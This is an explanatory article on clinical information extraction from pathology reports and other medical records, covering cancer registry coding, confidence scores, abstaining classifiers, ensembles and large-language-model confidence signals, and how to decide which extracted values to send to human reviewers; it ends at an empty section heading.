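# When automated extraction from medical records should defer to a person

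## Extracting facts from medical records, and the option not to answer

Hospitals record much of their information about patients in free text, such as pathology reports, scan reports, clinic letters and discharge summaries. Counting, comparing or searching for patients requires the same facts as codes. Clinical information extraction is the work of turning the text into those codes. For most of its history people have done this by hand, reading each record and filling in a form, but software now does a growing part of it. An extraction system is software that reads a free-text record and outputs a coded value for one or more fields. A field is one item on the form, such as the site of a tumour or the side of the body it is on. Extraction systems make mistakes, and one way to limit the damage is to let them withhold answers that are likely to be wrong and send those cases to a person.

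### One report and its fields

The clearest examples come from cancer registries. A US programme called SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) gathers cancer data from regional registries and trains its coders on sample reports. A presentation from the US National Cancer Institute, which runs SEER, reproduces a report on a 47-year-old woman who had a lump in her left breast in 1991. The surgeon removed the lump, some tissue from the top of the armpit, and then the breast with the rest of the armpit contents. The pathologist found an infiltrating duct carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer, which had spread to one lymph node.

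A registrar, a specialist who codes cancer cases from medical records, would take roughly these values from the report. SEER's training page *Pathology Report* lists these fields, among others.

| Field | What the report contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Primary site and subsite | "UOQ breast mass", in the clinical history only | C50.4: breast, upper outer quadrant |
| Histology (tumour type) | Infiltrating duct carcinoma | 8500 |
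| Behaviour | Infiltrating, with a metastasis | 3: malignant |
| Laterality | Left | 2: left |
| Lymph nodes positive | One | 1 |
| Lymph nodes examined | 18 in the mastectomy specimen, 1 in the separate armpit tissue | 19 |
| Grade | Cell features, but no grade | Not stated |
| Biomarkers | Nothing | Not stated |

Even in this short report, facts are easy to miss or misread. The final diagnosis accounts for only 18 nodes, and the nineteenth appears earlier, in the microscopic description. The lump measured 3 cm at gross examination, but the pathologist gave the whole tumour's size as 4 cm. The quadrant appears once, as an abbreviation. Other facts may be in a different document. SEER tells registrars to look for a missing subsite in the mammogram or ultrasound report, and warns that biomarker results often arrive in an addendum.

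### What one wrong value does

The damage from an extraction error depends on who uses the data. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* that population-based registries record every new cancer in a defined population so that governments can plan and evaluate cancer control. SEER takes in more than 850,000 new cases a year. One wrong tumour site among that many barely changes a national rate, but errors in the same direction add up and shift it.

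Researchers who reuse registry data inherit those errors, and in the best-documented example, people rather than software made them. SEER registrars recorded prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker that helps to stage prostate cancer, as three digits with an unwritten decimal point before the last, so 4.0 became 040. Anyone who typed 004 or 400 was off by a factor of ten. In a quality exercise in late 2014, more than 800 registrars coded from a set of 57 cases and made such errors at a rate of 18%, and the National Cancer Institute withdrew all PSA values from its research data. In the ASCO Post article *National Cancer Institute Pulls PSA Data From SEER*, David Penson, a health services researcher at Vanderbilt University, warned that the withdrawal would have major impacts.

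The alarm over PSA values turned out to be exaggerated. Adamo, Boten and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Prostate-Specific Antigen Laboratory Values*, compared the coded value with the supporting text in 50,277 prostate cancers from 2012. They found misplaced decimal points in 1.93% of cases, meaningful errors of any kind in about 5.7%, and errors that changed the disease stage in 0.83%. But nobody could have known this without checking the text, and SEER did not release a full corrected series, for 2004 to 2014, until April 2017.

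In clinical trial matching, staff or software search records for patients who meet a trial's entry criteria. Wrongly excluding a patient is worse than wrongly including one, because the excluded patient may never hear of the trial, whereas a wrong inclusion takes up some staff time when someone checks again before enrolment. In billing, a wrong code means a wrong payment and possibly a false claim.

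In direct care, a wrong value can reach the patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of a London man in his twenties who had been to hospital with tonsillitis. His family practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that drafts codes and a summary for incoming documents. The summary in his record listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with drug doses, and placed the hospital in "Health City". He was then invited to diabetic eye screening, apparently as a result. A nurse noticed the false diagnosis when he came in for a blood test. This is a single case, and the harm was an evening of worry, but a false drug list could have caused much more serious harm.

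A faulty software rule also produces the same wrong value in every record that triggers it, whereas a tired registrar's slips vary. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, cite code-mapping errors in QRisk2, a heart-risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people. Those errors arose in matching one list of codes to another, not in reading text, but an extraction system can spread an error in the same way.

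### Why an average does not settle it

Developers usually report a system's accuracy across a whole test set. A registry can use that figure to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to identify which records contain them. The figure can also hide very large differences in accuracy between fields and between diseases.

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, trained and tested a neural network on 1.04 million pathology reports from US registries. When it had to answer every time, it was right on behaviour for 98% of reports, on site for 91.8%, on laterality for 91.7%, on histology for 78.6% and on subsite for 68.7%. It got all five right on only 52.2%. Its accuracy on histology also varied by cancer type. The network correctly identified 95.3% of breast cancers whose reference label (the answer that testers treat as correct,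 usually one that a person assigned) was ductal carcinoma. It identified only 38.6% of those labelled mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, and it often mistook less common types for ductal carcinoma. A user who knows only the 78.6% average will therefore overestimate the network's accuracy on rare diagnoses and underestimate it on common ones.

Earlier systems showed the same uneven accuracy. *Automatic Classification of Cancer Pathology Reports* (Santos, Tariq and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 systems from 2010 to 2021, a period in which hand-written rules gave way to statistical classifiers and then to neural networks. One neural network in the review scored 0.98 on tumour behaviour but 0.64 on subsite. Large language models have since raised average scores. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 studies,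 including one on lung cancer in which GPT-3.5 reached 84% and GPT-4 reached 98.6%. In a Chinese pilot that Ding and colleagues describe, a language model coded tumours about as well as expert registrars, and better on some tasks.

Higher average accuracy reduces the number of errors but doesn't show which values are wrong. SEER uses about three million records a year, roughly 3.6 for each case. A system that read all of them with 99% accuracy would still enter about 30,000 wrong values a year in each field.

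If a person must check every extraction, the software saves almost no time on short documents. Checking a histology code from a one-page pathology report means reading the report, and a registrar who has read it can write down the code in seconds. The software can save more time on long charts, where most of the work is finding the right passage. Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, tested a system on 88,518 documents from 731 patients. When it supplied a draft answer with explanations drawn from the source text, manual screening fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. Checking everything is therefore sometimes practical, but it does not always prevent errors. The London practice required a person to review every document. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff spotted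 the false summary but got distracted and saved the wrong version.

### Accept or defer

The alternative is to check only some values. A value is accepted if it stands without a person checking it first. When the software defers, its value is withheld and the case goes to a reviewer, who may be a registrar, a chart abstractor, a coder or a clinician. Researchers also use the terms abstaining, rejecting and selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on how best to balance errors against refusals to classify. US cancer registries now apply it to live pathology reports.

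Two numbers drive the decision. The confidence score is a number meant to rank outputs from most to least likely to be correct. The threshold is the score below which the system defers. Suppose an extraction system codes the histology of 1,000 reports, and a registry then checks every answer as a test (the figures are invented):

| Confidence score | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
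| 0.95 and above | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| Below 0.70 | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

With the threshold at 0.90, the system accepts 800 of the 1,000 reports and sends the other 200 to the registrars. Coverage (the share of cases it accepts) is 80%, and the deferral rate (the share it sends to a person) is 20%. Of the 800 accepted values, 780 are correct, so selective accuracy (accuracy over accepted cases only) is 97.5% and selective error is 2.5%. In the 200 deferred reports, the software had extracted 60 wrong values and 140 correct ones.

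Moving the threshold to 0.95 cuts the accepted errors from 20 to 6. It also doubles the number of reports sent to registrars to 400, and 326 of those needed no correction. Whether 14 fewer errors are worth 200 more reviews depends on the consequences of an error, and the answer will differ between a registry and a clinic.

The scores in the table are also well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so outputs scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Calibration is easy to confuse with good ranking. If every score in the example were halved, reports that had scored 0.9 would score 0.45 but still be right 90% of the time, so the scores would no longer be calibrated. Their order would be unchanged, though, and a threshold of 0.45 would accept the same 800 reports. A badly calibrated system can therefore still defer well, provided someone sets the threshold from checked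 results rather than taking the scores at face value.

The share of reports that software must defer to make fewer errors varies widely. In *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (2025), deferring 27.1% of reports raised recall, the share of metastatic cases that the software found, from 0.894 to 0.969. Dhaubhadel and colleagues required at least 97% accuracy on each field, which their system reached by deferring 0.29% of reports for behaviour and 78.5% for histology.

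### Four situations that look alike

A case can need a person for several reasons, and a confidence score reflects only some of them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier studies of medical language models for grouping all non-answers together, although asking for more information about the patient and handing the case to a clinician are different next steps.

Sometimes the record does not state the fact. The 1991 breast report contains no grade, so "not stated" is the correct output, and a good system may give it a high score. Coding schemes often distinguish several kinds of missing information. For PSA, registrars had separate codes for a test whose result was missing from the chart, a test that nobody had done, and no information at all. People confuse these codes too. In 2.76% of the cases that Adamo and colleagues examined, the correction only replaced one kind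 of "unknown" with another. Deferring a case with a missing fact helps if the reviewer can open other documents, but a reviewer who has only the same page can only confirm that the fact is missing. A system with no "not stated" option is dangerous because it must put some value in the field, and the deferral rule will catch the invented value only if its score happens to be low.

In other records, the fact is there but the author was unsure of it. A pathologist may write that a non-small cell lung cancer is "consistent with" adenocarcinoma, one of its subtypes. Under the SEER rule that Dhaubhadel and colleagues quote, the registrar codes adenocarcinoma if a physician has confirmed it clinically or the patient is receiving treatment for it, and otherwise uses the broader code. The pathology report alone doesn't settle which code applies. A score threshold may miss these cases, because a classifier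 that has seen the phrase many times can give a high score to the code that usually goes with it. A rule that looks for hedged wording would catch them more directly.

Other records are clear but hard for the software. One lung biopsy report in the same study has a final diagnosis of moderately differentiated squamous carcinoma, but also a preliminary reading of "non-small cell carcinoma", a broader category that includes squamous carcinoma. The network chose the right code but scored it at only 0.68. With a threshold of 0.90, this report would go to a registrar, who would need a few seconds to agree. A deferral rule catches every case of this kind because a low score triggers it, but this creates unnecessary work, as with the 140 correct values in the example above.

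A threshold cannot catch a wrong value that has a high score. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that when a language model grades written answers, a wrong but definite label contains no signal that would route it to a physician. In the worked example, six errors score above 0.95, and a stricter threshold would catch them only by also deferring many of the 594 correct values around them. Finding such errors requires a check that does not rely on the score. A registry can have people audit a random sample of accepted cases, or it can compare the output with a second source. After the PSA episode, SEER added automated checks that compare the coded value with the text and flag mismatches for a registrar to resolve.

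An accepted answer can also be counted as an error when the software has read the report correctly. In another report from the lung and breast study, the pathologist described invasive ductal carcinoma and the software answered ductal carcinoma. This counted as wrong because the reference label was mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, which a registrar had probably taken from another document. Deferring to a reviewer would have helped only if the reviewer had that document too.

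### What exactly goes to the reviewer

The unit of deferral may be a field, a document or a whole patient case, and the choice greatly affects the deferral rate. Dhaubhadel and colleagues deferred between 0.29% and 78.5% of reports on any one field, but 87.3% of reports had at least one field deferred. If deferrals had been independent across the five fields, about 96% of reports would have had at least one. The gap suggests that the same difficult reports tend to be deferred on several fields.

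In theory, field-level deferral keeps the most automation. But a registrar who receives only the histology question still has to open and read the report, so accepting four fields out of five saves less than four-fifths of the time. Document-level deferral discards good values along with doubtful ones, but it matches how people work. It is harder when one document describes several things. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* explains that annotators give a whole report a single cancer site even when it covers specimens from different organs, so much of the text may be unrelated to the label.

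Registries need one set of values per tumour, not per report. *Integrating predictive coding and a user-centric interface* describes a lung cancer system built for that purpose, which reads all of a patient's reports from a period of about a year and a half and proposes values for 30 items. Combining reports reveals conflicts between them. A biopsy report may describe a tumour as in situ, meaning that it has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, while the report on the later operation describes it as invasive. The software can extract both values correctly and with high scores, and a rule that checks one document at a time will accept both. A person or a further rule still has to decide which value goes into the registry.

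## Confidence scores from text classifiers

A deferral rule needs a number for every answer. The classifiers that cancer registries adopted before large language models already produce these numbers. They are fairly small neural networks that choose one code per field from a fixed list by computing a probability for every code on the list. Researchers have turned those probabilities into confidence scores in several ways. They have also tried training a network to abstain, which takes more resources and, on the evidence so far, works no better.

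### From a report to a list of probabilities

*Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (Peluso, Danciu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps for preparing US pathology reports for a classifier. Software converts the text to lower case, removes stray characters and replaces numbers above 100 with a placeholder. If a report is longer than 3,000 words, the software keeps the last 3,000, because the final diagnosis tends to come at the end. It then converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that resembles the lists for words of similar meaning.

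A convolutional network runs filters along these vectors, and each filter responds to certain short phrases. The network in *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* has 300 filters each for runs of three, four and five words. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the report, so a report of any length is reduced to 900 numbers. A final layer for each field combines these numbers into one raw score per code. Peluso and colleagues also tested a hierarchical self-attention network, which builds a summary of each line from its words and a summary of the report from its lines.

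The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. With three codes and raw scores of 2.64, 1.61 and 0, the exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The probabilities always add up to one, even for a report that contains no information about the field. The sigmoid function instead converts each raw score separately, so every code can have a low probability at once.

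These probabilities are often too high because of how the network is trained. Training usually minimizes a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the registrar's code. The penalty is 0.36 when that probability is 0.70, 0.05 when it is 0.95, and zero only when it is 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability towards 1, even when the text supports two codes equally well or the registrar's code is wrong. As a result, the trained network can give high probabilities to wrong codes.

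### Four scores from the same probabilities

Peluso and colleagues compared four ways of reducing the list of probabilities to one confidence score. None of the four changes the network or the code it assigns.

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. Another is the gap between the two highest probabilities, which should be large when the classifier is confident.

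The entropy ratio is the highest probability divided by the Shannon entropy of the whole list, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one code has all the probability and grows as more codes share it. Unlike the other scores, the ratio can rise far above 1, so its threshold is not a number between 0 and 1.

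The Bayes-beta score estimates the chance that the answer is correct, using results on reports with known codes. It requires the share of answers that were right, and two curves from the beta family (a flexible set of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). One curve describes the probabilities that the network gave to its right answers and the other describes those it gave to its wrong answers. Bayes' theorem then combines them:

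chance correct = (share right × height of "right" curve) ÷ (share right × height of "right" curve + share wrong × height of "wrong" curve)

Suppose that 80% of answers were right and that, at a probability of 0.70, the "right" curve has a height of 1.78 and the "wrong" curve has a height of 1.32. An answer with that probability then scores (0.80 × 1.78) ÷ (0.80 × 1.78 + 0.20 × 1.32), or 0.84.

Which of two reports looks safer to accept can depend on the confidence score used. In this invented example, report A has one strong alternative to the top code, while report B has three weak ones.

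| Score | Report A: 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | Report B: 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| Gap between top two | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |
| Highest probability ÷ entropy | 0.70 ÷ 1.08 = 0.65 | 0.70 ÷ 1.36 = 0.52 | A |
| Bayes-beta | 0.84 | 0.84 | Tie |

Report A scores worse on the gap because its runner-up has a high probability, while report B scores worse on the entropy ratio because its remaining probability is more scattered. With a threshold of 0.50 on the gap, the software would accept B and send A to a registrar. With a threshold of 0.60 on the entropy ratio, it would accept A and send B to the registrar.

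Neither verdict is right in principle. A lung report whose probability is split between adenocarcinoma and non-small cell carcinoma resembles A, and testing is needed to show whether such reports are more error-prone than reports with scattered doubts. The choice of score matters only for fields with at least three codes. With two codes, the highest probability determines the other one, so the first three scores rank reports identically. Histology has more than 600 codes, so the scores can rank its reports quite differently.

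The Bayes-beta score ties in the example because it depends only on the highest probability. If a higher probability always makes a right answer more likely under the two curves, as one would hope, this score ranks reports in the same order as the highest probability does. It may be better calibrated, but a registry can accept the same reports with either score.

### Training the network to abstain

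Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, changed the training instead. Their deep abstaining classifier has one more output than there are codes. For a field with 70 tumour sites it computes 71 probabilities, and the extra one is the probability of abstaining. When that output is the highest, the case goes to a person. Nobody labels any training example "abstain". The network learns when to use the extra class from its loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For one example, it is:

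loss = (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ p) + α × ln(1 ÷ (1 − q))

Here p is the probability of the labelled code, q is the probability of abstaining, and ln is the natural logarithm. The network divides the remaining probability, 1 − q, among the real codes, and the labelled code's share is p ÷ (1 − q). The expression ln((1 − q) ÷ p) is therefore ordinary cross-entropy, calculated over the real codes alone. Because this is multiplied by (1 − q), a wrong code adds less to the loss when the network assigns more probability to abstaining.

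The last term penalizes abstention. It is zero when q is zero and grows without limit as q approaches 1. The parameter α (alpha) sets the weight of this penalty. With a very high α, the network never abstains and trains like an ordinary classifier. It can abstain on everything with almost no penalty when α is near zero.

If α = 0.5 and the labelled code has only 20% of the probability assigned to real codes, the loss without abstaining is 1.61. If the network puts 0.69 on the abstention class, the first term falls to 0.50 and the abstention penalty is 0.59, for a total of about 1.08, so training pushes the network towards abstaining. On an easy report, where the labelled code has a 90% share, putting 0.69 on the abstention class would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.62, so training pushes the network away from abstaining.

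Thulasidasan and colleagues show that the probability of abstaining rises as long as α is smaller than the first term of the loss. For a network that still gives abstention almost no probability, it starts to rise when the labelled code's share is below e<sup>−α</sup>, which is 61% for α = 0.5 and 22% for α = 1.5.

Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that with any fixed α, the abstention rate ends up at 0% or 100% if training runs long enough. As training continues, the network gets better at the training examples and eventually memorizes even the mislabelled ones. The first term then shrinks below α everywhere, and the network stops abstaining. If α is too close to zero, the network instead abstains on everything before it has learned much, and then stops learning.

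Their remedy is to change α during training. The network first trains without abstaining, for 20 passes through the data in their main experiments, while the software keeps a running average of the α below which abstaining would reduce the loss. Then α starts at a small fraction of that average, so the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and rises steadily to a final value. This prevents the abstention rate from sliding to 100% but not from drifting slowly to zero, so someone still has to monitor results on separate validation data and stop training in time.

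The 2019 experiments, which used photographs, show where a trained abstention class might beat a threshold. In one, the researchers scrambled the labels of every monkey picture in the training set. The abstaining classifier learned to abstain on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network gave many of them a probability of at least 0.9 for some animal, so a threshold would have accepted those answers, most of which were wrong. But the abstaining classifier's advantage across the whole test set was small. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the labels of pictures with a smudge on them, and the abstaining classifier did about as well as a plain threshold on the ordinary network.

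Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, applied the same loss function to about 320,000 pathology reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. They aimed for at least 95% accuracy on accepted reports while deferring no more than half of all reports, and prioritised the deferral limit when they could not meet both goals. For tumour site, deferring 24.5% of test reports raised accuracy from 92.0% to 98.8%. For histology, deferring 38.8% raised it from 77.6% to 90.3%, still short of 95%. Subsite accuracy reached only 73.7%.

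They also ran an ordinary network, without the abstention class, on the reports that the abstaining classifier had accepted. The ordinary network was right on 98.75% of them for site and 90.23% for histology, compared with 98.80% and 90.27% for the abstaining classifier. The special training had taught the classifier to pick out the reports that were safe to answer, as a confidence score does, but had barely improved the answers themselves.

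### Ensembles, and one network trained on their answers

Another approach aims to make the probabilities better reflect how likely the answers are to be correct. A network starts training from random numbers, and networks with different starts give somewhat different answers on hard reports. An ensemble combines the outputs of many networks trained from different starts. If half the networks choose upper gum and half choose lower gum, the combined probabilities will be near 0.5 each, even if every network gave its own choice a probability near 1.

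*Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* describes an ensemble of 1,000 convolutional networks. Running all of them on every report takes too much computing for most registries, so the researchers distilled the ensemble into one network. They ran the ensemble on the training reports and used its combined probabilities as new, soft labels. A report that a registrar had coded as upper gum might now be labelled "half upper gum, half lower gum". They then trained a single network of the original size on these labels, so it was no longer trained to push every probability towards 1.

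Softened labels can also correct mistakes in the registrar's codes. The researchers inspected reports for which all 1,000 networks agreed on a code other than the registrar's, and the registrar's code was wrong in every one. One report was coded as stomach, but its text described the oesophagus. Label smoothing, which takes less computation, moves a little probability from the registrar's code and spreads it evenly over all the others. But it treats lower gum and prostate as equally plausible alternatives to upper gum, and the researchers expected it to make deferral worse.

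The models were trained on 1.5 million reports from five registries and tested on 441,732 from a sixth. Each model's confidence score was its highest predicted probability, and the threshold was one that gave 97% accuracy on validation data from the first five registries. The table gives the share of reports accepted in the sixth registry, with accuracy on those reports in brackets.

| Field | Single network | Distilled network | Ensemble of 1,000 |
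|---|---|---|---|
| Histology | 23.9% (95.1%) | 27.2% (95.8%) | 34.2% (95.8%) |
| Subsite | 34.5% (94.4%) | 36.3% (94.8%) | 39.0% (94.6%) |
| Laterality | 87.8% (96.1%) | 88.5% (96.2%) | 89.6% (96.1%) |
| Site | 90.6% (96.1%) | 91.1% (96.3%) | 92.2% (96.2%) |
| Behaviour | 99.5% (97.7%) | 100.0% (97.6%) | 99.4% (98.0%) |

The ensemble accepted far more histology reports than the single network did and made slightly fewer errors on them. The distilled network kept about a third of that gain with a thousandth of the computation per report. For histology this meant 14,710 more accepted reports. At the paper's estimate of two minutes of reading per report, that would save registrars about 490 hours, but the actual saving would be smaller because many of those reports would still need a person for another field.

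A registry may need far fewer than 1,000 networks. The number of wrong histology codes with a probability above 0.97 fell most steeply over about the first ten networks and hardly fell beyond about 200. An ensemble of ten might be small enough to run without distillation, though the paper does not report how many reports an ensemble of that size would accept.

In the sixth registry, models reached the 97% target only on behaviour. Better probabilities reduced the shortfall on histology by less than one percentage point.

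### A learned abstention step for veterinary notes

The scores described so far work when each field has one right code. Many clinical documents need several codes, so there is no single highest probability to compare with a threshold. *DeepTag* (Nie, Zehnder and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in veterinary notes, which rarely carry diagnosis codes because animal medicine has no large insurance system that requires them. Its network, trained on 112,558 notes from Colorado State University, makes 42 separate yes-or-no decisions for each note, one per disease category. An average note carries eight codes.

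The network assigned exactly the right set of codes to only 48.4% of held-out notes from the university and 17.4% of notes from a private practice in California. A practice that wanted complete and correct coding would have to send many notes to a person. Nie and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which notes to send. The baseline prioritized notes directly from the network's 42 confidence scores. DeepTag-abstain added a small model that learned to estimate from the same scores how accurate the coding of the whole note would be.

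They then removed the least promising notes in steps, up to 90% of the total, and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose faster with DeepTag-abstain than with the baseline. One likely reason is that a learned function can allow for the same score being less reliable for some diseases than for others. On the university's notes, 92% of the network's "tumour" codes were correct, compared with 73% of its "congenital disease" codes. But the researchers tried several designs for the extra model, and some did no better than the baseline.

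Unlike the abstaining classifier, DeepTag-abstain leaves the original network unchanged, so anyone who has the network's scores and a set of coded notes can add such a step afterwards. It also ranks the notes, so the user can decide later how many to defer.

### Ordinary scores against the abstaining classifier

By 2024 the researchers who build classifiers for SEER already had their own abstaining classifier. Peluso and colleagues tested whether the four simple scores could replace it. They trained on 1,864,099 pathology reports from Louisiana, Kentucky, Utah, New Jersey and Seattle, set thresholds on another 398,266, and tested on 371,820 newer reports from the same registries, all from after 2017. The fields to extract were site, subsite, laterality and histology. They aimed for 97% accuracy on accepted reports, roughly what registrars achieve by hand.

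No network reached 97% on any of the four fields when it had to answer every time. When the networks could defer, every confidence score let them reach 97% on the newer reports. For the two hardest fields, histology and subsite, the software accepted only 31.1% and 40.3% of reports. That would still save registrars from assigning about 116,000 histology codes and 150,000 subsite codes in the test set. The self-attention network usually needed fewer deferrals than the convolutional one, and the gap between the top two probabilities was generally the best confidence score.

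A second experiment compared the scores with the abstaining classifier. The abstaining classifier settles on its own accuracy during training, so the researchers set the thresholds for the four scores to match that accuracy on the validation data. On the test reports, the best of the four scores deferred fewer reports than the abstaining classifier on every field. Subsite is the example that they give in full:

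| Subsite, 371,820 test reports | Entropy ratio | Abstaining classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reports accepted | 138,949 | 134,152 |
| Share accepted | 37.4% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy on accepted reports | 98% | 98% |
| Different codes among accepted answers | 132 of 312 | 108 of 312 |

The two methods differ in coverage by 4,797 reports, or 1.3 percentage points. The entropy ratio accepted answers for 24 more codes than the abstaining classifier, which is a more striking difference. The abstaining classifier concentrated its answers on common subsites, where high overall accuracy is easiest to reach.

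The 24 extra codes are weak evidence that the entropy ratio helps with rare cancers. A code counts even if the software accepted it for only one report, and the 98% accuracy is an average over all codes, so accuracy on the extra ones could be much lower. Even with the entropy ratio, 180 of the 312 subsites never appeared among the accepted answers.

They also applied the thresholds to 131,050 reports from California and 158,056 from New Mexico, whose registries had contributed no training data. In both states, the best of the four scores again deferred fewer reports than the abstaining classifier. But they picked the best score for each field after seeing the test results, from among the scores that had kept accuracy at 97% or more. A registry that has just started using the software can't do this because it has no checked answers. In each test, some simple score did at least as well as the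 abstaining classifier, but nobody could have been sure beforehand which one it would be. The gap and the entropy ratio are the safest choices, since they did best overall.

This result fits the 2020 finding that the abstaining classifier was no more accurate than an ordinary network on the reports it accepted. If the abstention class only ranks reports, an equally good ranking that takes little computation can replace it. Peluso and colleagues also attribute the abstaining classifier's higher deferral rates partly to the tuning of α during training, which tends to overshoot and make the network abstain more than the target requires.

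### The cost of changing the target

The abstaining classifier is harder to adjust than an ordinary network, which is a stronger argument against it than the difference in coverage. With an ordinary network, a registry that wants to move from 97% to 98% accuracy can re-sort its validation reports by score and pick a new threshold in seconds. It can also plot accuracy against coverage for all thresholds before choosing one, and choose different thresholds for histology and laterality.

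The abstaining classifier has to be retrained for each new target, which in the SEER work meant training on more than a million reports. Because α is a penalty for abstaining, a registry can't set it directly to the deferral rate it wants. Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2020) explain that the same α produces different rates on different sets of reports, depending on how noisy they are. When they applied the site classifier from Louisiana and Kentucky to reports from Utah and New Jersey, deferral rose from 24.5% to 28.9% with no change in α. The deferral rate can also drift with a fixed threshold on a simple score, but a registry can correct that by adjusting the threshold, without retraining.

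An abstaining classifier also produces probabilities for the real codes, and Thulasidasan and colleagues put thresholds on those in their image experiments. A user can therefore make such a network stricter after training, but this gives up the main reason for building it, which was to let training decide when to abstain.

### Later work

Later research on the abstaining classifier has put more emphasis on explaining its decisions. The 2025 system of Dhaubhadel and colleagues deferred 78.5% of reports for histology and 72.0% for subsite. The simple scores of Peluso and colleagues reached the same 97% target by deferring 68.9% and 59.7%, but on different reports and with a better network, so the deferral method does not account for all of the difference. The 2025 system was also clearly biased toward common codes. It never answered "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma". It deferred 94.1% of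 the breast cancer reports with that reference label and gave the rest other codes.

*ELM* (2025) applies the ensemble idea to newer models, using an ensemble of language models to assign pathology reports to tumour groups for population-based registries. The four scores are harder to transfer because they require a probability for every code on a fixed list, and a language model that writes its answer as free text does not produce those probabilities directly.

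## Confidence signals from large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. These probabilities apply to individual tokens rather than whole codes. The code C50.4 may take several tokens, and the probability of the last one is calculated as if the earlier ones were right. The same answer can also be worded in several ways, which divides its probability among them. If a model gives a probability of 0.50 to "left", 0.30 to "left breast" and 0.15 to "L", no single wording has a probability above 0.50, although all three mean the same thing and together have 0.95.

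Developers therefore use substitutes. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 of them for medical consultation and sorts them into scores computed from token probabilities, scores based on agreement between repeated answers, and confidence ratings that the model generates for its own answers. An extraction system can also check each value against the record in a second pass, or use signals from inside the network.

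### Token probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability for each code is to turn the field into a multiple-choice question. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a prompt with a numbered list of possible diagnoses and an instruction to reply with only one number. The answer is then a single token, and the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3" can be used much like a classifier's. This suits laterality, which has a handful of codes, but is awkward for histology's long list.

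For longer answers, software has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities. Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is one divided by this number. Suppose a code takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. The geometric mean is 0.83, which hides the doubt about the third token, and that token may be the digit that decides the code. The margin between the probabilities of the top two tokens at the weakest position shows the doubt more clearly. If the runner-up to the third token had a probability of 0.35, the margin would be only 0.25.

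Both scores use only the answer that the model wrote. *CeRTS* (Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses the other answers the model was likely to give. Extraction systems usually make the model write JSON, a format of named fields and values, which limits what can come next. CeRTS uses this structure to find all the likely outputs and their probabilities. On lung cancer discharge summaries, it separated right from wrong values better than the previous standard method with all eight open models tested, and was better calibrated with most of them. It performed poorly with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is probably because the reasoning has usually named the value already, so the model repeats it with a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

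Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces them. Anyone who runs an open model can see them, but companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting an empty list whenever the request also enforced a JSON format, as most extraction systems do. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.

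Token probabilities, even when visible, cannot show that the input was wrong. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a paper on business documents, points out that when scanning software misreads a page, a model will copy the misread text with high probability. Hospitals that receive reports as scans or faxes face the same problem.

A system's confidence may also fail to rise when its accuracy improves. Abumelha (2025) reports on a system that finds features in patient notes. Its F1, a score out of 1 that penalizes both missed and false findings, rose from 0.819 to 0.986, while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. A user who read 0.84 as the improved system's accuracy would have deferred far too many cases to a person.

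### Confidence that the model states

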